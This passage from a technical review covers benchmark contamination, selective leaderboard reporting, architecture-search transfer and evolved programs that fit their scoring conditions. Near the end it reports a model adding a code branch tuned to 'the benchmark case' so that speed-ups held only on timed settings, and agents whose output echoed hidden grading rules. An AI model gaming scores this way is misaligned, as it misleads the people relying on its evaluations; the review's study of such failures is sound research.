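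The regular drops in accuracy seen on rebuilt tests are also common under larger shifts. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted accuracy on the original distribution against accuracy after a shift, using the probit scale. The points usually lay near a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and for 98.4% between satellite images from earlier and later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. Where this pattern holds, a design that is more accurate before the shift is nearly always more accurate after it, and a design specialized to the original distribution would appear below the line.

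This pattern is empirical and has known exceptions. For animal photographs from new camera locations, the line accounted for only 53.6% of the variation among models trained from scratch. The fit was even worse for tissue images. Models that scored 95% on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of chance, to 95% at a new hospital, so the familiar-hospital score would be almost useless for picking the best model.

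*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relation between accuracy before and after a shift can even reverse. This can happen when training data is mislabeled and inputs contain nuisance features, which are unrelated to the right answer. A model can fit the bad labels by relying on nuisance features, and this barely lowers its accuracy until a shift changes them. A relation that fits well across dozens of points of accuracy is also a poor guide to how designs one or two points apart will compare after a shift, and many search gains are about that size.

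### Three ways to inflate a language model's score

A language model's training data may have included the test questions or very similar material. Its developer may also have tested several versions and published only one. These two possibilities need different checks.

| Cause | How the score rises | What exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked items | Test questions or answers enter the training data | New questions of the same kind |
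| Practice on the task type | Training covers similar material but no test items | Giving all models the same practice |
| Selective reporting | The developer tests several versions and publishes the best | Scoring the published version again |

**Leaked items.** Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a new version of GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems. Human annotators wrote its 1,205 problems without help from language models, matching the old problems on number of steps and size of answer. People asked to spot the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.

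The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both. On ImageNet, by contrast, every model's score fell. If GSM1k were harder, the leading models and the human solvers should have struggled too. The drops were also concentrated in certain model families, affecting nearly all the Phi and Mistral models. Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k test set, with a rank correlation of about 0.6, which suggests partial memorization. Even so, Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

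Leaks have since become easier to demonstrate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models without later training as assistants) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them continue generating text. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced other questions from the same test, with their answers. Over repeated runs it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K. When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This correction is harsh, because the model could presumably solve some of those items unaided, but it also misses any leaked item that the model paraphrases or fails to reproduce.

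For agents, the leaked material can be the hidden tests. The same study used an automatic judge to count the tasks on which a model's output, while it worked, included a grading rule that appeared nowhere in its instructions. The judge found 9 such tasks out of 63 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and 1 out of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. In one music task, the newer model's output included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Those ranges could come from ordinary musical knowledge, so the difference between the two versions is better evidence of leakage than any single example.

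Other rebuilt tests from 2026 found large drops in accuracy, but the causes are less certain. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns a problem into a template, a generator of valid inputs and a program that computes the answer, so that it can produce new instances at will. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 84.5% on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 70.3% on fresh instances of them, and every model did worse. Leaked problems could explain the drop, since all the models may have trained on such a well-known contest. But the contest's writers may also have chosen convenient numbers, and random replacements could be harder to work with.

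MaxxBench results are similarly hard to interpret. The benchmark changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* replicated the test and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changes are as small as requiring lowercase filenames, so it is less plausible that the scores fell because the tasks became harder. But both models fell by similar amounts, so the results cannot rule out that explanation as GSM1k's unaffected models did.

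*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses a different check. It removes parts of test items that models shouldn't be able to infer, then asks the models to fill them in. Three frontier models succeeded much more often on established benchmarks than on newly generated ones.

A model can improve on a benchmark without seeing any of its items, by training on the same type of task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same additional examples, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for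 MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, and both differences shrank to half a point.

The researchers could also create the advantage by giving only the older models this practice, which raised their scores by 9 and 22 points, similar to the gap between the generations. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage in the usual format, which is based on the probability a model assigns to each answer. A large advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Memorizing leaked answers should have helped in both formats, so familiarity with multiple choice is the better explanation.

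A rebuilt test such as GSM1k cannot detect specialization to the benchmark's distribution, because practice on arithmetic problems also helps with new arithmetic problems. Screening training data doesn't remove this specialization. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks for overlap with 3,251 benchmark items. This is a sensible guard against leaks, but tasks that pass can still be good practice for the benchmark.

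**Selective reporting.** Chatbot Arena rates models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer. To test how much chance alone could change a rating, they entered the same model twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

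Those ratings had 95% margins of about 21 points, or a standard deviation of nearly 11. If 27 equally good versions each had that much independent noise, the highest rating would overstate the model's true strength by about 20 points on average. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in strength.

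Private testing also gives a company more user prompts to train on, an advantage separate from selective reporting. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

Rankings can change even when the tasks stay the same. *SWE-ABS* (2026) wrote stricter tests for half of the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-benchVerified. The top five agents lost 14.6 points on average, and all of the top 30 changed rank. This result concerns a faulty scorer more than reuse of the test set, and agents with similar scores can swap places after small changes. But the leader fell to fifth, and the ranking changed much more than it did on ImageNetV2.

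### Whether the record covers automated search

Roelofs and colleagues conclude that substantial overfitting is unlikely in ordinary machine-learning work, and they question whether limiting test-set reuse makes results more reliable. Automated search differs from that work in several ways, and the number of queries may be the least important. One Kaggle speech-recognition contest received 24,263 submissions on 3,171 public items, nearly eight per item, yet its public scores were not inflated relative to its private ones. A harness search that tries 60 candidates on 113 tasks makes only about one query for every two tasks. However, many teams made the Kaggle submissions, while a search loop passes all its results to one proposer.

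Test-set size is a more serious difference. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to Epoch AI, an AI research group, far fewer than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. With one attempt per task, chance variation in a score is about nine times as large on 113 tasks as on 10,000. Many agent benchmarks therefore resemble the Kaggle outliers more than the contests behind the reassuring average. Hu and Tang's instruction searches likewise inflated scores far more on 16 search items than on 256.

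Kaggle entrants also get less feedback than many harness proposers. Blum and Hardt note that Kaggle limits how often entrants may submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports their scores. Many harness proposers read full traces of every attempt. *BAITBENCH* (2026) distinguishes test information that reaches a model through related samples, near-duplicate inputs, and repeated queries to the evaluator. Writing new tasks and screening training data address the first two, but a search loop queries the evaluator repeatedly by design, so it can overfit a benchmark that no model has trained on.

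Mania and colleagues found high similarity among networks from an automated search, which is good evidence that the image record extends to searches over layers and connections. Nobody has shown the same for programs or harnesses in general. Two programs can agree on nearly every input and differ only where one has a special branch for a test case, and similarity would not protect the score there. Kaggle entrants could also have tailored individual predictions, since they had the unlabeled test items, but the private ranking gave them no reward for it, and a plain search loop has no such ranking.

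The record is therefore reasonable evidence about network searches on large image sets, but weak evidence about code-writing searches on a hundred tasks. Even for networks, it is reassuring only about overfitting to the test items, not about distribution shift. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by more than 11 points when Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the original distribution, and the tissue classifiers show that deliberately changing the data source can also destroy the ranking of models.

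## Neural networks found by search, tested on other data

A network found by search on one image dataset usually does well on similar images, but on other kinds of data it may do no better than a network picked at random. Researchers test this by training a design that scored well on one dataset from scratch on another. Only the layers and connections carry over, so any lost advantage comes from the design, not from weights fitted to the old images. Comparisons with random designs complicate these results by showing that search often added little accuracy in the first place. Most of the accuracy came from the search space and the training recipe, both designed by people.

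### Building a network from cells

Most of these searches design only a small block, called a cell, and stack copies of it to make the network. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) uses a search space small enough to examine completely. Each cell has four nodes joined by six edges, and each edge applies one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection that passes the data on unchanged, or a zero operation that removes the edge. That gives 5^6 = 15,625 possible cells. Every network stacks its cell 15 times, in three groups of five, and the surrounding layers are the same for all candidates. Dong and Yang trained every network on three image datasets and published the results, so researchers can look up a design's accuracy without training it.

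Larger search spaces rule this out, and most searches over them use weight sharing. Researchers train one big network, the supernet, that contains every candidate, and score each candidate with the weights it inherits. *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) reports that this cut the compute for a search from thousands of GPU-days to one. The search typically runs on a small proxy dataset such as CIFAR-10 with a short stack of cells. Researchers then build a longer stack from the winning cell, train it from scratch, and sometimes move it to a larger dataset such as ImageNet.

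Each of these steps can change which design is best. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + tau)/2. Yu and colleagues compared rankings under weight sharing with rankings after separate training and found a tau of 0.195 for image networks with seven-node cells. The two rankings therefore agreed on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. For a small space of recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, tau was about zero.

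The effect of the number of cells is less clear. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) trained 32 designs with two different numbers of cells and found a tau of 0.54 between the two rankings, which they present as evidence of a "depth gap". But when they trained 32 designs twice with the same number of cells, changing only the random seed, tau was 0.48. Much of the change in ranking may therefore come from training noise among nearly equal designs.

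### A searched network that lost on faces

In 2019, Jiang and colleagues tested how well a network that a search had found on CIFAR-10 transferred to other data. They compared it with ResNet-20, a hand-designed network with skip connections, which they widened so that the two had similar numbers of layers and parameters. They trained both networks in the same way on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on a large collection of face photographs, then tested the face-trained versions on three standard face-recognition sets.

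| Test | Searched network (%) | ResNet-20 (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.43 | 94.15 | +1.28 |
| LFW (faces) | 97.85 | 98.36 | −0.51 |
| CFP-FP (faces) | 88.97 | 89.99 | −1.02 |
| AgeDB-30 (faces) | 86.33 | 88.28 | −1.95 |

The design seems to have specialized to CIFAR-10's distribution. Such a search normally scores candidates on some of the training images, so a 1.3-point lead on the test images suggests that the design had not merely overfitted to the images used to score it.

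One comparison can't establish that. Jiang and colleagues give a single figure for each network on each test, with no error bars. The three face results also come from the same pair of trained networks, so they are closer to one result than to three. On LFW, which has 6,000 pairs of photographs, the half-point gap is about 31 pairs. A more basic problem is that any two designs might rank differently on objects and faces, even if neither came from a search. Blaming the search would require showing that searched networks lose more on faces than random networks from the same search space do, and this experiment has no random networks.

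Jiang and colleagues blame the skip connections, which their search chose on very noisy evidence. They instead keep the skip connections of a good hand-designed network and search only over the operations. On a larger face-recognition network, this raised accuracy by 0.07 points on LFW and CFP-FP and by 0.27 on AgeDB-30, with 24% less computation. That search used face photographs from the start, so the result is better evidence of efficiency than of transfer.

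### How much the search contributed

Yu and colleagues compared three search methods with random selection on the benchmarks the methods were developed on. These were CIFAR-10 for image networks and Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, for recurrent networks. ENAS searches with reinforcement learning, DARTS with gradient descent, and NAO with a model trained to predict which designs will do well. Yu and colleagues ran each method ten times with different random seeds, then trained the winning designs from scratch, along with designs drawn at random from the same space. The text score is perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

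| Source of the design | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Penn Treebank perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NAO | 96.86 | 61.99 |
| ENAS | 96.79 | 59.88 |
| DARTS | 96.62 | 60.61 |
| Random | 96.44 | 60.13 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the methods significantly outperforms random sampling. This is slightly too strong for CIFAR-10, where ENAS and NAO beat random sampling with p-values of 0.01 or less in the paper's own t-tests. That advantage is probably real but less than half a point. On text, no method was reliably better than random sampling, and NAO was worse.

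The three methods failed to find the best designs available. The best of the 423,624 image networks in NAS-Bench-101, an earlier table of results, reaches 95.06% accuracy, while the best design that any of the methods found in ten runs each reached 93.33%. Yu and colleagues calculated the chance that a method's best design would beat all of ten random picks, and got 62% for NAO, 24% for DARTS and 7% for ENAS. When they removed weight sharing and gave NAO and ENAS each candidate's accuracy after separate training, the chances rose to 92% for NAO and 90% for ENAS. Search can work well in this space when the scores that guide it are accurate, so unreliable scores explain much of the methods' poor performance.

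Yang and colleagues compared eight methods with random sampling and also measured what else affects accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Change | Effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Simplest to most elaborate training recipe | more than 3 |
| Worst to best of 214 random designs | 1.4 |
| Random sampling to the best search method | 0.7 |
| Deliberately poor operations to the usual ones | 0.2 |
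| A different random seed | 0.1 on average, 0.4 at most |

The elaborate recipe trains for longer, widens the layers and distorts the training images in more ways. With it, the best of eight random designs reached 98.15%, a quarter of a percentage point below the best published result at the time. A paper that introduced a new search method and a new recipe together could easily attribute the recipe's gain to the search.

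Given these baselines, the search space is at least as likely to be the cause as the search itself when a searched network falls well behind a hand-designed one on new data, as happened on faces. If the search added only half a point over a random design, it had little advantage to lose. People refined the search space over several years, mostly by checking results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The search methods themselves may also be tuned to CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues ran all eight on four more image datasets: CIFAR-100, which has 100 object classes, and one each of sports, scenes and flowers. Each method searched afresh on each dataset, but with settings its developers had chosen on CIFAR-10. Seven of the eight methods beat random sampling on CIFAR-10. On the other four datasets, the eight methods beat it in 20 of 32 cases, and the average improvement in accuracy fell from 0.27% to 0.10%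 of the random baseline's score.

CNAS had the largest improvement on CIFAR-10, but both it and NAO did worse than random sampling on the other four datasets. P-DARTS beat random sampling on all five. With eight runs per method, these averages are noisy, and the difference between 0.27% and 0.10% could be chance. Still, Yang and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on one dataset may not suit another.

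### Similar photographs

NAS-Bench-201 allows a much larger transfer test than the one on faces. Dong and Yang ran searches on CIFAR-10, then looked up how well the winning designs performed when trained on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-16-120, a set of 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels. Random search tries designs at random and keeps the best, so it is a stronger baseline than a single random pick. The figures for both are averages over 500 runs.

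| Design | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet-16-120 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | 93.97 | 70.86 | 43.63 |
| Random search on CIFAR-10 | 93.70 | 71.04 | 44.57 |
| Evolutionary search on CIFAR-10 | 93.92 | 71.84 | 45.54 |
| Best in the space for each dataset | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 |

This result is the opposite of the one on faces. The evolved designs matched ResNet on CIFAR-10, where the search ran, and beat it by 1.0 and 1.9 points on the other two datasets. Part of this increase arises because designs' scores differ more on harder datasets. The best possible design beats ResNet by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.7 on ImageNet-16-120. But the evolved designs also beat those from random search on all three datasets, so the benefit of evolving them on CIFAR-10 carried over to the other data.

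Dong and Yang found that rankings of all the designs agree well across the three datasets, but that the agreement drops sharply when only the best designs are ranked. A search on CIFAR-10 can therefore weed out bad designs for CIFAR-100, but it is much less reliable for choosing among good ones.

DARTS failed in this search space, settling on a cell made entirely of skip connections that scored 54.3% on CIFAR-10 and 15.6% on CIFAR-100. Dong and Yang describe this as DARTS overfitting to the design. This report treats it as a different failure, because the design already performed badly on the dataset used for the search. Dong and Yang suggest that the cause may be the original DARTS settings, which its developers chose for another search space.

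### Unfamiliar kinds of data

The strongest evidence of specialization comes from data that are not photographs. In *NAS-Bench-360*, Tu, Roberts and colleagues (2021) assembled ten tasks, including CIFAR-100 and problems from medicine, physics, biology and audio. They trained all 15,625 designs from NAS-Bench-201 on two of these tasks: NinaPro, which involves recognizing hand gestures from electrical signals in the muscles, and Darcy Flow, which involves predicting the final state of a fluid from its starting conditions.

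The ranking of designs on CIFAR-100 closely matched their rankings on other photographs, but it had no correlation with their rankings on NinaPro or Darcy Flow. Picking designs for either of those tasks by CIFAR-100 accuracy would work about as well as picking at random. The comparison covers every design in the space, so the result doesn't depend on the search method or on a single design that scored well by chance.

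Noise may account for some of the disagreement, since Tu and colleagues trained each design only once on the new tasks. Those tasks also have only 3,956 and 1,100 examples, compared with CIFAR-100's 60,000. They also measured how much each operation, such as a 3×3 convolution, contributes to performance across the search space. The pattern was nearly the same on three photograph datasets, very different on NinaPro, and different again on Darcy Flow, which suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation.

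Tu and colleagues also tested searching afresh on each task, which avoids the transfer problem. They ran GAEA, an improved search algorithm, in the DARTS space and compared the results with Wide ResNet, a hand-designed image network, and with expert designs for each task. The errors on five of the ten tasks follow, and lower is better.

| Task | Wide ResNet | Search in the DARTS space | Expert design |
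| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 (% wrong) | 23.4 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| Photographs projected onto a sphere (% wrong) | 85.8 | 48.2 | 67.4 |
| NinaPro, hand gestures (% wrong) | 6.8 | 17.7 | 8.7 |
| Land cover from satellite data (% wrong) | 15.5 | 12.5 | 19.8 |
| Darcy Flow (relative error) | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.008 |

The search beat Wide ResNet on seven of the ten tasks and the expert design on three. It still won those seven when Wide ResNet had an equal budget for tuning its training settings. This is a respectable record for a search space designed around photographs. But on NinaPro the searched network made more than twice as many errors as Wide ResNet, and on a sound-recognition task it did far worse than the expert design.

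The search was at least partly to blame for the failure on NinaPro. TE-NAS, a method that scores designs without training them, found a network in the same DARTS space with 9.7% errors, against GAEA's 17.7%. It also cut the error on Darcy Flow from 0.026 to 0.012. But it did worse than GAEA on the spherical photographs, with 56.9% errors against 48.2%, so neither method is a safe choice for a new kind of data.

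Tu and colleagues also tested DenseNAS, which needs less computation and has a different search space. Random search in that space matched or beat DenseNAS's own algorithm on eight of the ten tasks. The random baselines showed on CIFAR-10 that the choice of search space can matter more than the search algorithm, and this result extends that finding well beyond that dataset.

### The same objects in altered images

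Most practical shifts are milder than a change from photographs to muscle signals. The objects stay the same, but the pictures are blurred, drawn by hand or taken against odd backgrounds. In 2024, Ho, Vo and colleagues built a benchmark for such shifts, OoD-ViT-NAS, described in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. It covers vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and use attention to relate them. They drew 1,000 designs at random from each of three search spaces (tiny, small and base) and tested all 3,000 on ordinary ImageNet and eight altered versions of it. These versions include noisy images, sketches, images in artistic styles, images with computer-generated backgrounds, and photographs selected because they fool existing classifiers.

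The choice of design affected accuracy more on altered images than on ordinary ones. Within the three spaces, accuracy on ordinary images varied by 1.1, 2.3 and 0.6 points, while accuracy on altered images varied by 3.8, 4.9 and 2.7 points on average, and by as much as 11.85 points on one kind of shift. The range also widened as Ho and colleagues made the corruption more severe.

Ordinary accuracy only weakly predicted accuracy after a shift. The rank correlation between the two was fairly high only for ImageNet-P, whose images differ little from the originals. Ho and colleagues also divided one search space into 30 bands by number of parameters and took the design with the best ordinary accuracy in each. A normal search would aim to find these designs, but they were generally not the best ones after a shift.

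The straight-line pattern that Miller and colleagues found doesn't contradict this, because the designs in any one of these spaces differ by at most about two points.

Each of the 3,000 transformers in Ho and colleagues' benchmark inherited its weights from one of three supernets instead of being trained separately. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with inherited weights did as well as separately trained ones. But Yu and colleagues found that weight sharing badly distorted rankings in other search spaces, so these transformers might also rank differently if trained separately.

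Ho and colleagues also tested several formulas that predict a design's accuracy without training it. All of them predicted shifted accuracy less well than ordinary accuracy, and none did better than counting the design's parameters. The parameter count had an average tau of 0.46 with ordinary accuracy and 0.36 with shifted accuracy, compared with 0.42 and 0.34 for the best of the specialized formulas.

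The most useful single feature was the embedding dimension, the number of values the network uses to represent each patch. Increasing it from 768 to 840 in a standard transformer raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions, from 41.6% to 48.3%. A standard transformer with about three times as many parameters reached only 44.3%. This is again one comparison, but embedding dimension also had the strongest correlation with accuracy on shifted data in the broader benchmark. Depth (0.19) and the number of attention heads (0.07) correlated only weakly.

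### Searching against generated shifts

If ordinary validation images are a poor guide to shifted ones, a search could use shifted images instead. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *NAS-OoD*, had a second network, the generator, make them during the search. Let α stand for the architecture, w*(α) for its weights after training on the original images x, and G for the generator. The search then solves

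min over α, max over G, of L(w*(α), α, G(x))

where L is the loss on the generated images. The generator tries to make images that the network gets wrong, and the search looks for an architecture that gets them right anyway. Solving this exactly would be too expensive, so each step makes small updates in turn:

1. The generator turns a batch of training images into a new style.
2. The network's weights move to reduce its loss on the original images.
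3. The generator changes to increase the network's loss on the new images.
4. The architecture changes to reduce that loss.

Without further limits, the generator could succeed by producing nonsense. Bai and colleagues therefore penalize it when a separate classifier no longer recognizes the original object in the new image, or when the generator cannot turn that image back into the original.

They tested the method on NICO, a set of animal and vehicle photographs in which the backgrounds and poses differ between training and test.

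| Source of the design | Average accuracy on NICO (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 78.7 |
| DARTS | 79.6 |
| SNAS | 83.0 |
| ISTA-NAS | 83.6 |
| NAS-OoD | 85.2 |

NAS-OoD scored highest, ahead of the best earlier method for handling shifts, which reached 82.7% with a network almost four times as large. Bai and colleagues attribute the weak result for DARTS to overfitting to the training distribution, but their random baseline doesn't support this very well. All three ordinary searches did better than random designs under the shift, and ISTA-NAS beat them by about 5 points, compared with 6.5 for NAS-OoD. Ordinary search therefore seems to have helped, and generating shifted images added perhaps another 1.5 points, though that figure is uncertain because NAS-OoD and ISTA-NAS differ in more than the generator.

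A design chosen to withstand one set of shifts may not suit a different task. Bai and colleagues took designs found on NICO and on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and used them to recognize fingerprints from phone sensors that the network had not encountered in training. A design found by searching on the fingerprint data scored 98.8%, and designs from PACS scored 97.7% to 98.4%. The design from NICO's animals scored 94.4%. The one from NICO's vehicles, chosen to withstand new backgrounds, scored 90.7%, below the 93.1% of a hand-designed ResNet-18 with ordinary training. Bai and colleagues suggest that the weaker designs may have had too few parameters.

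### Searching for flat minima

*GeNAS* changes what the search maximizes and uses no shifted images. Training moves a network's weights toward a minimum, a point where the loss is lower than at nearby points. If the minimum is flat, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue in *GeNAS* that a network in a flat minimum should also cope better when the data change, because a shift in the data moves the loss surface slightly and the network's loss stays low.

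To measure flatness, they add random noise to the trained weights θ at increasing strengths σ₁, σ₂, …, σₜ and record the loss L at each one. The design's score is 1/(R + D), with

R = the sum over i of |L(θ + noise of strength σᵢ₊₁) − L(θ + noise of strength σᵢ)| / (σᵢ₊₁ − σᵢ)

D = L(θ + noise of strength σ₁) / σ₁

R is small when the loss rises slowly as the noise grows. D is small when the loss is low to begin with. The score includes D because a bad network's loss can be high without rising at all as the noise grows. On NAS-Bench-201, the score's tau with true CIFAR-10 accuracy was 0.18 without D and 0.60 with it.

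Jeong and colleagues compared flatness with two other search targets, validation accuracy and "angle", which measures how far the weights have turned during training. They searched on three datasets and then trained every winning architecture from scratch on ImageNet. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| What the search maximized | Search on CIFAR-10 (%) | Search on CIFAR-100 (%) | Search on ImageNet (%) |
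| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation accuracy | 75.32 | 75.37 | 74.78 |
| Angle | 75.70 | 75.00 | 75.09 |
| Flatness | 75.95 | 76.05 | 75.49 |

Flatness scored highest in every column, by 0.25 to 1.05 points. More surprisingly, in five of six cases, a design found on one of the small CIFAR datasets did better on ImageNet than the design found by searching on ImageNet itself. If these searches specialized strongly to their dataset, the designs found on ImageNet should have scored highest. The gaps between columns are under a point and have no error bars, so they don't show that searching on a proxy dataset is better, but they suggest that moving from CIFAR to ImageNet hurt performance little, if at all, here.

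The flatness-based design also kept its advantage under some shifts. It beat the design that the accuracy-based search found on CIFAR-100 by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet and by 0.5 on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that existing classifiers get wrong, it scored 5.65% against 3.91%, a large relative gain, though both networks still misclassified more than 94% of the images. After further training for other tasks, it scored about one point higher at finding objects in photographs and 0.9 points higher at labeling every pixel of a street scene.

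### Architectures for language models

These experiments, from 2019 to 2024, mostly used image networks with a few million parameters and search spaces that people had narrowed beforehand. More recent systems remove much of that narrowing by letting language models write the new architecture as code. ASI-ARCH, released in 2025, uses language-model agents to propose, program and test designs for linear attention, which requires less computation than the standard attention mechanism in language models. It ran 1,773 experiments and produced 106 designs that beat human-made ones on its benchmarks.

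ASI-ARCH searched with models of about 20 million parameters and retrained the promising designs at 340 million. Retraining measures each design again, which removes some of the luck in picking winners from so many candidates. But increasing model size 17-fold is different from changing the tasks or data, and 340 million parameters is still small for a language model.

Random baselines like those from image search would give a stricter test of such systems. Beating a human-made design shows that the whole process works, including the human-made starting point, the training recipe and the number of attempts. Crediting the agents' judgement would require comparing their designs with the best of an equal number of random changes to the same starting point, and then training both on data not used in the search.

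## Evolved programs: code inspection and rescoring on new inputs

An evolved program's code often shows why a gain does or doesn't carry over to new inputs. In an audit of GPU programs, most of the 53 speed-ups carried over, but 16 didn't, usually because the code was fast only in the settings that the search had timed. Some evolved contest programs and bin-packing rules failed more badly, while a scheduling rule that Google uses in its data centers also worked under new conditions. Some causes of failure don't show in the code, so reading a program can't replace running it under new conditions.

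### A circuit that depended on its chip

The classic example is the electronic circuit in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997). An evolutionary algorithm configured a corner of an FPGA, a chip whose internal connections software can reset, to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit had 100 logic cells and no clock. Each cell passes on a signal within nanoseconds, so there was no obvious way to time waves that last tens of thousands of times longer, and many people thought the task impossible.

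A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbors. The algorithm kept a population of 50 strings and loaded each one onto the physical chip. It then played ten half-second bursts of the two tones and scored the circuit by the gap between its average output voltages for each tone. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect, switching cleanly between 0 and 5 volts when the tone changed.

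Thompson then froze cells to find out which ones mattered. Most did not, but some did even though no wire connected them to the output. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Neither a simulation of the circuit as digital logic nor a copy built from separate components reproduced its behavior. The search had scored circuits by their physical behavior on one chip, so it could exploit any property of that chip, including ones a digital designer would avoid.

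The circuit worked much better on new inputs than on new hardware. It classified other frequencies sensibly, with one steady output above 4.5 kHz and the opposite output below 1.6 kHz, but it worked less well on another chip of the same type. It worked across the range of temperatures the chip had been at during evolution, which was about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for one of the two tones became unsteady.

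Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's fitness fell by about 7%, though another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there. After 100 more generations in the new location, performance was perfect again, but the best circuit had adapted only to that location. When Thompson moved the population back, that circuit lost fitness and a different member did best.

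The circuit worked over the whole range of temperatures that the population had been exposed to, which suggested a better approach. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches and held at different temperatures, with a range of supply voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's quirks would then score badly. He cautioned that success was not certain, since no search could include every possible condition.

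*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports the same weakness in a different kind of circuit. The evolved oscillators came close to their target frequencies, but their actual frequencies changed with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another. They also met the scoring goal through a harmonic of the target frequency, which is closer to exploiting a faulty scorer than to overfitting.

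### GPU programs that were fast only where timed

Programs are much easier to explain than Thompson's circuit. Gallego ran a search loop on 22 GPU tasks, 12 from cryptography and 10 from scientific computing, using Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to propose code. The loop timed each program on three settings and scored it zero if it gave a wrong answer on any of them. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the winner on one more setting that the search had not used. The instructions asked for code that would work for any setting and did not encourage the models to game the score.

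Of the 65 runs, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured settings. Of these programs, 37 were also at least 5% faster on the new setting. Of the other 16, two gave wrong answers, ten ran slower than the starting program, and four ran at about the same speed. The table sorts these 16 by cause, with one example of each. Speeds are multiples of the starting program's speed.

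| Cause | Programs | Example | Measured settings | New setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast only in the measured settings | 9 | Sumcheck (Opus 4.7) | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong outside the measured settings | 2 | Lookup proof (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 36.5 | Wrong answer |
| Suited only to the measured data | 3 | Bucket sums (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room to improve on the new setting | 2 | Wave simulation (Opus 4.7) | 1.26 | 1.00 |

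Sumcheck is a step in a cryptographic proof that multiplies d tables of numbers. The value of d was 2 in every measured setting and 3 in the new one. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch that ran only when d was 2, with three carefully arranged multiplications and no loop. Opus 4.7 called this "the benchmark case" in its explanation. Every other value of d went to a general routine that the search never timed. The program still followed the literal instructions, because it read d when it ran.

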